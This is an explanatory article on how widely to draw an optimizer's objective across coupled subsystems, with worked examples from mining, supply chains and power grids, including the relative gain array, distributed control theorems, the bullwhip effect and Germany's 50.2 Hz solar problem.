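# How widely to draw an optimizer's objective across coupled subsystems: mines, logistics, power grids and AI agents

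## What an objective boundary is, and who has to draw one

Most large industrial operations consist of parts that affect one another. A mine breaks rock that a mill grinds. A warehouse that ships late leaves trucks waiting in the yard, and a power station that stops without warning shifts its load onto other stations and lines. Each part is a subsystem, with its own inputs and outputs and usually its own operators. A coupling is the effect of a decision in one subsystem on the results of another.

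An objective boundary is the line between the effects an optimizer's objective counts and those it ignores. Someone has to draw this line for each decision-maker in an operation, and the choice of control arrangement fixes it. Under local control, each subsystem has its own controller, whose objective and authority stop at the edge of that subsystem. A single end-to-end optimizer has an objective and authority that cover all the subsystems. In coordinated local control, which lies between these two, several controllers each act on one subsystem, while prices, shared plans or a shared objective steer them toward a common result.

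Economists at the RAND Corporation were asking where to draw this boundary in the early 1950s. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts mostly adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", and warned that good arithmetic on the wrong criterion answers the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, explained that the problem always remains because no firm or government can weigh all its options at once. It hands narrower problems to its departments, and each department then needs some test of success. A sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense can still lower the firm's profit, as can a foreman who minimizes rejects. McKean thought that choosing the test was part of the analyst's job, because clients can describe their general aims but seldom supply a criterion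 anyone can calculate with. If the analyst doesn't choose, the department's budget usually determines the test by default.

### Controllers, objectives and constraints

A controller is a device, program or person that measures a process and adjusts something in response. The simplest controllers keep one measured quantity at a target value, called a setpoint, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In a mill, such a controller might adjust the feed of rock to keep the weight inside the drum at its setpoint, without evaluating whether that setpoint is a good one.

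An optimizer chooses targets or actions to minimize or maximize a number, such as cost per tonne, called its objective. It must also respect constraints, which are limits that hold however much money breaking them would save. In running a power grid, for example, cost is the objective and the "N-1 criterion" is a constraint. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), system operators run the cheapest power plants first unless reliability requires otherwise. Reliability includes the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to remain secure after the unexpected loss of its most important generator or transmission facility.

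An optimizer nearly always gets a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for everything people care about. McKean's running example was a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. The firm wants profit, but its staff can't fully trace how each delivery method affects profit, so they look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours.

Much of the engineering literature concerns model predictive control, which refineries and chemical plants have used since the 1980s. The controller contains a mathematical model of the process. At each step it measures the current state and calculates the series of moves that minimizes a cost function over a set stretch of time ahead (the horizon) without breaking a constraint. It carries out only the first move, then measures and plans again with the horizon moved one step forward. This limits the damage from a wrong model,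 because each plan starts from a new measurement. The horizon is also a boundary, in time, since whatever happens after it counts only if the designer adds a term for it.

### Counting, observing and deciding

People who say that a controller "covers" the mill may mean that its objective includes the mill's costs, that it receives the mill's measurements, or that it can change the mill's settings. An operation can draw each of these boundaries in a different place. The objective boundary is what the objective includes, the observation boundary is what the controller measures or is sent, and authority is the set of decisions a controller or agent may take without asking anyone.

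Sanders (1963), in *The Application of a Theory of Multi-Level Systems to Optimization Problems*, adopted a definition of decentralized decision-making in which each decision-maker gets a share of the decisions and its own criterion. Sanders also separated the variables a manager controls from those the manager may be able to observe but cannot directly change.

*Distributed Model Predictive Control*, by Pannocchia, compares three ways to control a plant with several interacting units. In all three, each unit has its own predictive controller that can move only that unit's inputs, so authority stays the same. In the decentralized scheme, each controller's model omits the neighboring units. In the noncooperative scheme, the models include the neighbors' influence and the controllers can exchange plans, but each controller minimizes only its own unit's cost. In the cooperative scheme, each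 controller minimizes a weighted sum of all the units' costs. Moving from the decentralized to the noncooperative scheme gives the controllers more information, but only the cooperative scheme changes their objective. Similarly, a live feed of the mill's electricity use would not change a blasting program's plans if the program's objective includes only drilling and explosives.

The standard formal model of cooperative multi-agent learning has the same split. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model in which each agent chooses its own actions from its local observations, while the team receives one joint reward. The objective therefore covers the whole team, although each agent's observation and authority are narrow.

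Human organizations do something similar, apparently on purpose. In field studies described in *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation*, Simons (2010) found that managers were accountable for more than they controlled in most situations. Simons suggests that senior management wants this gap because it pushes people to innovate and to navigate a complicated organization. Such a manager can call the colleague who controls what they don't, but software can do the equivalent only if someone has built a channel for it.

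### A mine, a delivery network and a power grid

At an open-pit metal mine, engineers design the blast by choosing the spacing and width of the holes and the amount of explosive. A dispatcher directs the shovels and trucks that take the broken ore to a crusher. The crushed ore goes onto a stockpile, which evens out the flow into the mill, where control-room operators and their software set the feed and the speed. Trains and a port may come next, often run by other companies. In Australia's Hunter Valley coal chain, many companies share this transport stage. *Modelling the Capacity of the Hunter Valley Coal Chain* (Boland, McGowan and colleagues, 2013) describes around 11 producers, two track owners, four train operators and three terminals, shipping about 140 million tonnes a year. The producers and service companies had set up a coordinator to raise the capacity of the whole chain. In a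 simple example, the chain would lose 30 hours if three five-hour track repairs and a fifteen-hour terminal repair all happened at separate times, but 25 if one track repair took place during the terminal's shutdown. The coordinator's objective covers both the track and the terminals, and it receives everyone's maintenance schedules, so it can spot this overlap. But it has no authority to reschedule the work and has to negotiate new dates with the companies that own it.

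In a delivery network, suppliers decide when to make and send their goods. Warehouse managers, usually with stock-control software, decide how much to hold and what to pick first. A dispatcher or a routing program assigns loads to vehicles, and someone else assigns drivers and loading crews to shifts, within the legal limits on working hours. These may be departments of one firm or a dozen separate companies. Their decisions affect one another, as in McKean's example of a machinery firm. Suppose the firm's delivery department compares its own trucks with the railway and counts only its own costs. That comparison would leave out effects on the rest of the firm. Using trucks for some deliveries may leave other goods in shipments too small to fill a railcar, and another department then pays more to move them. Trucks might also give the firm more freedom in choosing where to build plants, and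 McKean noted that their sides could carry advertising.

A power grid has tighter couplings than either, because at present it is hard to store large amounts of electricity economically and because current flows along every available path, not just the one a planner would prefer. Plant operators run the generators, and in many regions competing generators bid prices. The system operator decides which generators run, typically hour by hour, and automatic controls make finer adjustments in between. Protective relays on the lines are about as local as controllers can be. They monitor quantities such as current and voltage, and automatically open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. Often a relay reconnects the line after a preset delay, in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the relay disconnects the line again and leaves it off. The system operator has a far wider view, but not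 necessarily wide authority. The regional operators that do this job in parts of the United States are not part of any government and, according to the US Department of Energy, have no enforcement authority over power plants, lines or substations.

### A mine and a mill with two costs

A small example shows what moving the objective boundary can do. Let x be blasting effort. Blasting costs the mine x²/2 dollars per tonne of ore, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Harder blasting breaks the rock into smaller pieces, which are cheaper to grind, and the mill's grinding cost is 8/x dollars per tonne. x cannot go below 1, because the shovels could not dig the coarser rock that would result.

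| Blasting effort x | Mine's cost | Mill's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 7.17 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

A manager responsible only for the mine's cost blasts as little as possible, which means x = 1 and a total cost of 8.5. Joint optimization instead minimizes the total, x²/2 + 8/x. At x = 1, a small increase in effort costs the mine 1 per unit and saves the mill 8 per unit. In general, the extra cost per unit is x and the extra saving is 8/x², and the two are equal when x³ = 8. The best choice is therefore x = 2, which lowers the total by 29%, to 6.

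Getting there quadruples the mine's own cost, which on a departmental report would look as if the blasting manager had lost control of the budget. Letting the mill decide does not help either. The mill's cost keeps falling as x rises, so a manager who counted only grinding would ask for the maximum blasting, x = 4. The total there is 10, which is worse than if the mine had decided alone.

The starting proportions are roughly realistic. *Distribution of Operating Costs Along the Value Chain* (Mboyo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes five years of records from an open-pit copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Milling cost $6.18 per tonne, 59.1% of the total from drilling to flotation (the step that separates the copper minerals from the rest), while blasting cost about 44 cents, or 4.2%. The ratio is 14 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 in the example at x = 1. Each figure is per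 tonne handled at that step, and the mine also blasts a lot of waste rock that never reaches the mill, so its yearly costs for blasting and milling are much closer than the ratio suggests. The direction of the effect also has support, at least in simulation. *Cost-Integrated AI Meta-Models for Mine-to-Mill Optimisation* (Nobahar, Xu and Dowd, 2026) used more than three million simulated scenarios and found that finer fragmentation lowered the total cost of crushing and grinding despite the higher spending on explosives. Yet *Integrating AI and Simulation for End-to-End Mine to Mill Optimisation* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes optimization across the whole chain as still uncommon in the industry.

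Real mines don't always fit the formula. Kristy-Ann Duffy and Walter Valery, two consultants writing in CIM Magazine, argue that joint optimization doesn't just mean using more explosive, because the right intensity depends on the ore and the equipment. The cost curve can also be nearly flat. In the case study behind *Application of Enterprise Optimisation considering Ultra High Intensity* (2018), total production cost stayed within 20 cents of $12 per tonne as the amount of explosive per cubic meter of rock more than tripled, from 1.2 to 4.3 kilograms. The benefit was in output. Where grinding power was the bottleneck, production capacity could rise by up to 40%, and the net present value of the enterprise grew by 26% over the same range of blasting. An optimizer with cost per tonne as its proxy objective would have found almost nothing to gain, even with the mill inside its boundary.

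A price on coarse ore could bring the mine to x = 2 without a joint optimizer, and a third cost that neither mine nor mill bears, such as dust over a nearby town, would change the best answer again. But on the two costs given, the wider objective is clearly better. In theory, the same reasoning supports widening it further to include the railway, the port and the power station that supplies the mill, because if the model is right, making every decision to minimize total cost can never give a higher total than deciding some other way. In practice, a designer has to weigh the gain against lost slack, lost override and uncounted externalities. Slack is the stock, time, spare capacity or reserve that nobody needs while everything goes to plan, so cost-cutting tends to remove it. Override is the power of a person on the spot to refuse, change or suspend an optimizer's decision. Uncounted externalities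 are the costs and benefits that still fall outside the objective boundary, however wide it is.

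## Measuring how strongly the subsystems affect one another

Almost every part of a mine or a power grid affects the others a little, so a designer dividing one into subsystems can rarely avoid cutting links and instead tries to cut only weak ones. *Decomposition of Nonlinear Dynamical Networks via Comparison Systems* (2018) calls this split the critical first step in designing distributed control, because a poor split can affect every later step, from designing the local controllers to checking that they are stable together. In some systems the physical layout determines where to split, but in others the designer has to measure how strongly the parts affect one another.

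### Strong links inside, weak links between

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out when it is safe to ignore weak links. They studied "nearly decomposable" systems, whose subsystems are weakly linked, whereas earlier studies had dealt with systems that split into fully independent subsystems. The links can be written as a table with a row and a column for every variable, where each cell holds the strength of one variable's effect on another. In a nearly decomposable system, the variables can be ordered so that all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε.

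Their example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature.

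The two speeds can be far apart. In a made-up example, two rooms have two cubicles each. A cubicle's temperature moves toward that of the other cubicle in its room at 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference between them, and toward that of each cubicle in the other room at 0.005 degrees per hour for every degree of difference. Differences within a room then shrink at a rate of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.005 = 2.01 per hour, so they halve about every 21 minutes. The difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 per hour and takes about 35 hours to halve.

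Someone controlling one room can therefore ignore the other over an hour, but not over a week. By then, one thermometer per room is enough, because the cubicles in a room no longer differ in temperature. Ando and Simon's general result is that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. For a control designer, this suggests leaving the fast differences inside each subsystem to local controllers and giving a slower coordinator one number per subsystem.

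The stockpile between a crusher and a mill creates a similar separation. While the pile is large, an hour's stoppage at the crusher hardly changes the mill's feed, and the mill's operators can judge the supply of ore mostly from the pile's height. The pile buffers the mill less against changes in the size and hardness of the rock, because these changes still reach the mill, only later and somewhat evened out by mixing.

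The accuracy of the approximation depends on more than weak links between the parts. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the error to the largest coupling ε between groups and to properties of the groups themselves, including how hard each group is to split further. For example, if a thick wall divided one room, the links between rooms would be as weak as before, but one thermometer reading would no longer be enough to describe that room's temperature.

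Control engineers use the same idea as a rule of thumb. In *Multivariable Feedback Control*, Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) distinguish plants that are decoupled in space, where separate controllers can work side by side, from plants that are decoupled in time, where controllers can work in layers. In a typical chemical plant, the lowest layer acts within seconds, the supervisory layer within minutes, local optimization hourly, site-wide optimization daily, and scheduling over weeks. If each layer responds at least about five times faster than the one above, the designer can largely treat them separately, because the slow layer's changes barely disturb the fast one and the exact settings of the fast controllers have little effect on the slow layer.

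### The relative gain array

A building couples its rooms through the heat that flows between them. Controllers add further coupling, because a thermostat that reacts to the heater next door changes how much that heater can warm its own room. In 1966 the control engineer Edgar Bristol proposed the relative gain array to measure this effect, and it is still a standard tool.

Suppose each of two rooms has a heater and a thermostat, and the wall between them leaks. The gain g₁₁ is the number of degrees by which one more unit of heat from heater 1 eventually warms room 1. Likewise, g₁₂ is the gain from heater 2 to room 1, g₂₁ from heater 1 to room 2, and g₂₂ from heater 2 to room 2. Small changes u₁ and u₂ in the heaters then change the two temperatures by

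y₁ = g₁₁u₁ + g₁₂u₂

y₂ = g₂₁u₁ + g₂₂u₂

Now turn up heater 1 twice, under different conditions. The first time, thermostat 2 is off, so heater 2 stays where it was and room 1 warms by g₁₁ per unit. The second time, thermostat 2 is on and holds room 2 exactly at its setpoint. Keeping y₂ at zero requires u₂ = −(g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁, and that change in heater 2 affects room 1 as well. The net effect on room 1 is now g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂ per unit. The relative gain λ is the first effect divided by the second:

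λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂))

If λ is 1, thermostat 1 works the same whether or not thermostat 2 is on. The table gives three other cases. In all three, each heater warms its own room by 1 degree per unit.

| Heater 2's effect on room 1 (g₁₂) | Heater 1's effect on room 2 (g₂₁) | Heater 1's net effect on room 1 with thermostat 2 on | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
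| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With λ = 1.25, turning on the other thermostat reduces heater 1's effect by a fifth, and separate thermostats work fine. With λ = 5, it reduces the effect by four-fifths, and the two thermostats mostly cancel each other out.

With λ = −1, heater 1's effect on room 1 reverses once thermostat 2 responds. One more unit from heater 1 warms both rooms by a degree. Thermostat 2 then cuts heater 2 by one unit, which cools room 1 by 2 degrees and leaves it a degree colder than before. Thermostat 1 turns heater 1 up further, and the error grows. *Decentralized control and decoupling*, a lecture by Johansson, shows two separately tuned controllers going unstable in this way at cross gains of −1 and −2, whose product is also 2.

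An easy remedy for the reversal is to swap the thermostats so that each one controls the other heater. Each row and column of the array always adds up to 1, so the relative gain after the swap is 1 − λ. In the third case, where λ = −1, this is 2, which is workable. In the second case, where λ = 5, it is −4, so neither pairing is good. The case for putting both heaters under one controller is therefore stronger when λ = 5 than when λ = −1.

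Skogestad and Postlethwaite give an example in which the relative gain array picks the less obvious pairing. A plant mixes sugar and water into a drink that is 20% sugar, and must control the total flow and the sugar content. The relative gain for controlling total flow is 0.2 with the sugar valve and 0.8 with the water valve. The water valve, which carries the larger stream, should therefore control the total flow, and the sugar valve should control the sugar content.

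A plant with a large λ can be hard to control even with a single joint controller. Hovd and Skogestad (1992), in *Simple Frequency-dependent Tools for Control System Analysis, Structure Selection and Design*, show that a relative error of 1/λ in one gain is enough to make the model singular, so that no controller could set the two outputs independently. At λ = 5, that error is 20%. If g₁₁ were 0.8 instead of 1, both heaters would warm the two rooms in the same proportion. In their textbook, Skogestad and Postlethwaite report a λ of 35.1 for a distillation column, for which the error is just under 3%. Gains in a real plant often can't change one at a time like this, because the same physics links them. Even so, Skogestad and Postlethwaite treat values of about 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a plant is fundamentally hard to control, and they warn against using controllers that invert the model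 of such a plant.

### What the relative gain misses

The formula contains the product g₁₂g₂₁, so if either cross gain is zero then λ is 1, however large the other one is. Skogestad and Postlethwaite work through a case where the first input moves the second output five times as strongly as the second input does, while the second input has no effect on the first output. If both loops are equally fast, changing the first setpoint by one unit moves the second output up to about 2.5 units away from its setpoint. To keep this error below 1, the first loop has to run about five times slower than the second. For such cases, Hovd and Skogestad propose a variant called the performance relative gain array, which multiplies the inverse of the gain matrix by the plant's diagonal gains. For this plant it contains an entry of −5, which reflects the strong one-way effect.

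The mine and mill in the earlier example are also coupled in only one direction. Blasting effort changes the cost of grinding, but the mill's operation doesn't change the cost of blasting. The relative gain would be 1, even though choosing the blasting effort jointly lowered the total cost by 29%. Bristol's measure concerns whether controllers disturb one another while holding their setpoints. To find out whether those setpoints are the right ones, a designer has to compare costs.

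The best pairing also depends on how fast the controllers are meant to act. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyze a large pressurized vessel, of a kind used offshore to separate oil and gas, with one valve for liquid and one for vapor. For very slow and very fast changes, the relative gain array favors the natural pairing, in which the liquid valve controls the liquid level and the vapor valve controls the pressure. For changes with a period of around ten minutes, it favors the reverse pairing, which has a relative gain of about 0.75, against 0.25 for the natural one. The reverse pairing is better when the process has a delay of five seconds, and the natural pairing is better when the delay is one second. A relative gain calculated only from long-run averages would not show this dependence on speed.

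Plants with more than two loops can behave worse than their relative gains suggest. Hovd and Skogestad constructed a three-loop plant in which every chosen pairing has a relative gain of exactly 1. They tuned each loop by a standard method so that it was stable alone, but the loops were unstable together until the controllers' gains were reduced by a factor of 125. They point out that pairing on values near 1 is an unproven engineering rule of thumb. The other entries in the array are −5 and 5, which are a warning sign to anyone who reads the whole array and not only the diagonal.

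### How much of a network each controller needs to observe

In a grid with a hundred nodes, the designer also has to decide how many nodes should send measurements to each controller. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical answer for a standard control problem in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*. The model is linear, so each node's next state is a weighted sum of its own and its neighbors' current states and control actions. The objective is quadratic, so it sums the squared deviations and squared control effort across the whole network and over all future time.

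For this problem, the best central controller sets the action at node i to a weighted sum of the states of all the nodes, u_i = −Σ K_ij x_j, where K_ij is how strongly node i reacts to the state of node j. The "κ-distributed" controller uses the same weights but sets K_ij to zero whenever j is more than κ links away from i. At κ = 0, each node reacts only to its own state, and once κ reaches the largest distance between any two nodes, the controller is identical to the central one.

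Once κ is large enough for the system to be stable, the main theorem bounds the extra cost compared with central control by a constant times δ^κ, where δ is between 0 and 1. The constant grows with the square of the initial disturbance. If δ is 0.8, each additional link of observation lowers the bound by a fifth, and ten more links lower it by almost 90%.

Shin and colleagues first prove that the weight K_ij is at most a constant times ρ^d, where d is the distance between the two nodes and ρ is again below 1. If the number of distant nodes grows more slowly than 1/ρ^d, their combined weight is small, so dropping those weights changes the controller only slightly. The central controller's stability margin absorbs this change. Because the disturbances die out over time, the small losses at each step add up to a small total.

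Shin and colleagues argue that distant nodes matter less because the best anticipatory response to their disturbances is smaller, not because the disturbances take time to arrive. The central controller anticipates, so in a connected network a disturbance anywhere can change the action everywhere at once. The response shrinks with distance because the controllers can stabilize the system with bounded control effort and the objective penalizes any deviation that would otherwise persist. If either condition comes close to failing, δ approaches 1 and the decay becomes very slow.

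Two simulations tested the result. The first controlled temperature in a building with 100 zones arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, with a time step of one second and a heat-exchange coefficient of 0.05 between neighboring zones. The second controlled frequency on the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test grid in which a "bus" is a node where lines, generators and loads meet. In both, the error in the weights and the worst-case extra cost fell exponentially as κ rose, except at some high values of κ, where limited numerical precision may have interfered. They fell faster when the actuators were more powerful and the objective put more weight on deviations. The grid test was stylized, with a time step of five microseconds and an inertia of 10⁻⁵ kg·m², which is tiny for a power station. It therefore supports the theorem on a realistic network layout more than it supports any particular κ for a real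 grid.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes a known linear model and no hard limits on states or actions. Real systems have such limits, such as a line's maximum load or a heater's maximum output, but Shin and colleagues leave them to future work. This is a large omission for mines and grids, where a problem in one part often spreads to another because something has reached its limit.

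The number of nodes at distance d must also grow more slowly than exponentially. This holds on a flat grid, where the number rises roughly in proportion to d, and on a line, where it never exceeds two. It fails on a tree that branches at every node, so no single guarantee holds for such trees of every size. In a delivery network where every depot connects to one central hub, any depot is two links from any other, so κ = 2 already amounts to central control and the theorem offers no advantage.

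Zhang, Li and Li (2022) show in *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* that local couplings alone don't guarantee local control. Their counterexample is a chain of 100 nodes in which each node's state grows by 10% per step if left alone, and each actuator pushes on its own node and one neighbor. The best controller gives substantial weight to nodes far along the chain, because correcting one node disturbs the next, correcting that one disturbs the node after it, and the corrections do not get smaller along the way. When the states shrink by 10% per step instead, the weights decay with distance. Zhang and colleagues also prove a decay result for a broader class of networks than the one Shin and colleagues studied, though the decay rate worsens slowly as the network grows.

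Based on their analysis, Shin and colleagues recommend building a system from blocks that can each be stabilized and can each cancel the effects of neighboring blocks. In a building where only some zones have heating and cooling, this works if the blocks touch one another only at zones that have it. A designer can therefore sometimes create a good place to divide the system by putting an actuator there.

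The theorem justifies narrowing what each controller observes, but not the objective it optimizes. Every κ-distributed controller uses weights from solving the central problem for the whole network, so it serves the common objective even at κ = 0. If a mine used the theorem to justify a blasting program that receives no live data from the mill, the program's objective would still have to include the mill's costs.

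### Partitioning a plant automatically

A large plant can be divided into groups of units in too many ways to compare them all. Ten units can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025) notes that the partitioning problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. It sorts existing methods into five classes: optimization, step-by-step algorithms, community detection, game theory and heuristics. The applications it covers include power systems, water networks, wind farms, chemical processes and transport.

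Community detection is a method from network science, used to find groups such as circles of friends. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same nodes had their links placed at random. In an unweighted network with m links, a group with L internal links and D link-ends in total contributes L/m − (D/2m)² to the modularity.

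In a simplified mine, drills, shovels and trucks all affect one another, as do the crusher, mill and flotation. Each group has three links, and one more link joins the trucks to the crusher, for seven in total. Cutting between trucks and crusher gives two groups with three internal links and seven link-ends each, so the modularity is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Keeping all six units together gives 0, and moving the crusher into the mine's group gives 0.12. Modularity is highest for the cut that most people would draw by eye, which is reassuring, and the same method is useful for systems with hundreds of units.

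The "fast unfolding" algorithm is a common way to search for the best grouping. As *Distributed simultaneous state and parameter estimation of nonlinear systems* (2022) describes it, every node starts in its own group. The algorithm tries moving each node into each neighboring group and keeps the move that gives the highest modularity. It then merges each group into a single node and repeats. *Distributed economic predictive control of integrated energy systems for enhanced synergy* (2023) adapts the procedure to split an integrated energy system for distributed predictive control, and adds an upper limit on the number of subsystems.

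Modularity does not measure whether anyone could control the resulting groups. *A general partitioning strategy for non-centralized control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025) presents a newer method that addresses this. The method first turns the plant's model into a network whose nodes are the inputs and states, and whose links show how much each variable changes the next value of another. It then finds the smallest units that contain at least one input and one state, so that each has something to control and something to control it with. Finally, it merges these units into larger ones, guided by a "partition index" that weighs interactions inside the groups against interactions between them, with a separate setting for group size. In case studies with distributed predictive control, the resulting partitions reduced computation time and cost compared with conventional strategies,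 while control was as good or better.

All these methods need link strengths, and raw link strengths depend on units. Recording a flow in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies its values by a thousand, which could shift the cut. The relative gain avoids this problem because its units cancel. For other measures, Skogestad and Postlethwaite advise dividing each input and output by its largest expected or desired value. This scaling removes the dependence on units but doesn't account for money. A physically weak link can still be expensive, as when a small change in rock size slightly raises the cost per tonne across several million tonnes.

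### Signs that a cut is in the wrong place

Operators can measure Bristol's ratio on the running plant, without a model. They put the controller on the far side of the cut into manual, make a small change on the near side, and record where the near-side measurement settles. Then they repeat the change with the far controller on automatic. If the drum's load rises by 10 tonnes in the first test and by 2 in the second, λ is 5 and the cut runs through a tight coupling. If the load rises in the first test but falls in the second, λ is negative. Tuning the loops in sequence can hide this problem, so the plant may run well for months and then become unstable when someone switches one loop off or a valve reaches its limit. Alarms that start after another department switches a loop on or off are therefore worth tracing across the cut.

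Slow tuning is a less obvious symptom. If engineers can keep two controllers stable only by making one respond slowly, they may have put a boundary between variables that respond at similar speeds. The delay is sometimes harmless, such as when the level in a large tank can drift for an hour. But if the slow controller protects the bottleneck, the delay reduces output every day.

The information people ask for can also be a sign of a badly placed boundary. When the boundary is well placed, one or two aggregate numbers, such as the tonnes in the stockpile, describe the neighboring subsystem well enough. If the mill's operators keep phoning the pit to ask which bench the ore came from, tonnage is not an adequate measure of the coupling. The pit probably affects the mill mainly through the hardness or size of the rock, so either the coordinator needs that number too or the boundary should move.

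Designers can check the observation range by adding measurements one link at a time. In the setting that Shin and colleagues studied, the benefit of adding more should fade after a few links. If it doesn't, the network may resemble the 100-node chain, where corrections travel without shrinking. If a central controller's weights on distant nodes are all close to zero, it is collecting data it hardly uses.

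Finally, the best partition of a nonlinear plant can change with the operating point, because link strengths depend on it. Riccardi and colleagues allow for links that appear or vanish as the operating point changes. A partition that changes completely between half load and full load is a poor basis for a permanent boundary. The usual data also comes mostly from ordinary days, so it contains little information about couplings that appear only under stress, such as the link between crusher and mill when the stockpile runs out.

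## Finding the couplings that local controllers miss

A controller can do its own job correctly and still help cause the wider system to fail. The damage often spreads through an effect that no controller's objective includes. A designer who finds such an effect can widen an objective to include it, give a controller better information, or change the controller's local rule. These remedies differ greatly in the resources they require, and widening the objective isn't always the most effective.

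### The bullwhip effect

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that customers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders to wholesalers varied a lot and the wholesalers' orders to P&G varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculate how large the effect is when every stage of a supply chain follows a sensible rule for its own stock.

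In each period, a retailer averages the demand of the last p periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on the way, up to L times that average, where L is the lead time for a delivery. Part of the order replaces what customers just bought, D_t. The rest adjusts the stock to the new target. When the averaging window moves forward, D_t enters and D_{t−p} drops out, so the average changes by (D_t − D_{t−p})/p and the target by L times as much. The order is therefore

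q_t = D_t + (L/p)(D_t − D_{t−p}) = (1 + L/p)D_t − (L/p)D_{t−p}

If demand is independent from one period to the next and always has the same variance, the variances of the two terms add up, with each coefficient squared:

Var(q)/Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For a retailer that also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecast errors, this is a lower bound.

With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12. Suppose customers normally buy 100 packs per period but once buy 110. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 114. Five periods later, the 110-pack period drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the retailer orders 96. A wholesaler that receives only the retailer's orders treats the 14 extra packs as new demand and adds another 40% to them. If it also receives the sales figures, it adds only 4 packs of its own.

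| Stage | Extra packs ordered, seeing only orders | Extra packs ordered, seeing final demand | Variance ratio, seeing only orders | Variance ratio, seeing final demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 14 | 14 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 19.6 | 18 | at least 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Manufacturer | 27.4 | 22 | at least 9.53 | 6.28 |

Without shared data, the ratios multiply, and 2.12 × 2.12 × 2.12 is about 9.5. The exact figure in this example is higher, about 13.5, because a large order now makes a small one likely five periods later, and the next stage's rule amplifies that pattern. With shared data, the lead times add up instead, so the manufacturer's ratio comes from the original formula with L = 6.

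The retailer's rule accounts for its own stock but not for the costs that erratic orders impose on suppliers, who have to hold more safety stock or capacity. The most common recommendation is to share the sales data. Chen and colleagues show that this reduces the effect but does not eliminate it, even if every stage uses the same data, forecasting method and ordering policy.

In this example, a better local rule helps more than sharing data. If each stage averages over ten periods instead of five, the ratio per stage falls to 1.48 and the exact figure for three stages falls to about 3.8, with no shared data. Halving the lead time would do the same, since only L/p matters. The longer window makes the retailer react more slowly when demand really changes. A retailer that had to pay for its suppliers' idle capacity might accept that delay without being told to, so a wider objective could work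 too. Neither sharing data nor smoothing forecasts would remove the swings from promotions, which make customers and retailers stock up and then stop buying. Chen and colleagues suggest steady low prices to deal with those swings.

### German solar panels and the 50.2 Hz problem

In Germany, engineers found a dangerous coupling before it caused a blackout. The European grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use. Until April 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect if the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz.

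ENTSO-E (2013), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, explains that such cut-offs protect people when part of a local network disconnects from the main grid. Without them, small generators could keep that part live. An unusual frequency is a sign of disconnection, so the generator switches itself off when it detects one.

The rule makes sense for a single rooftop, and when engineers wrote it, small generators mattered little to the grid. By 2011, about 9 GW of solar capacity had the same threshold. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry, compares this with the European grid's balancing reserve, which could cover a loss of up to 3 GW. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could therefore have become, within moments, a shortage up to three times the size of the reserve. The rule was meant to ensure local safety, not the stability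 of the European grid. The inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, weren't faulty. VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the German electrical engineering association, notes that installers had always set them according to the rules of the day.

The remedy was a better local rule. New inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. Technicians set older models that can't do this to cut off at different frequencies, so that their combined output falls in nearly the same way. If 9 GW of cut-offs were spread evenly over that range, each extra tenth of a hertz would remove about 0.7 GW, well within the reserve. No inverter needs data about the others, because each can measure the frequency itself.

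Changing the rule was much easier than updating the solar systems already installed. The plan covered about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts that started operating after September 1, 2005. According to the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a set of slides on the research behind the plan, most would need a site visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems far above 100 kilowatts. The estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system.

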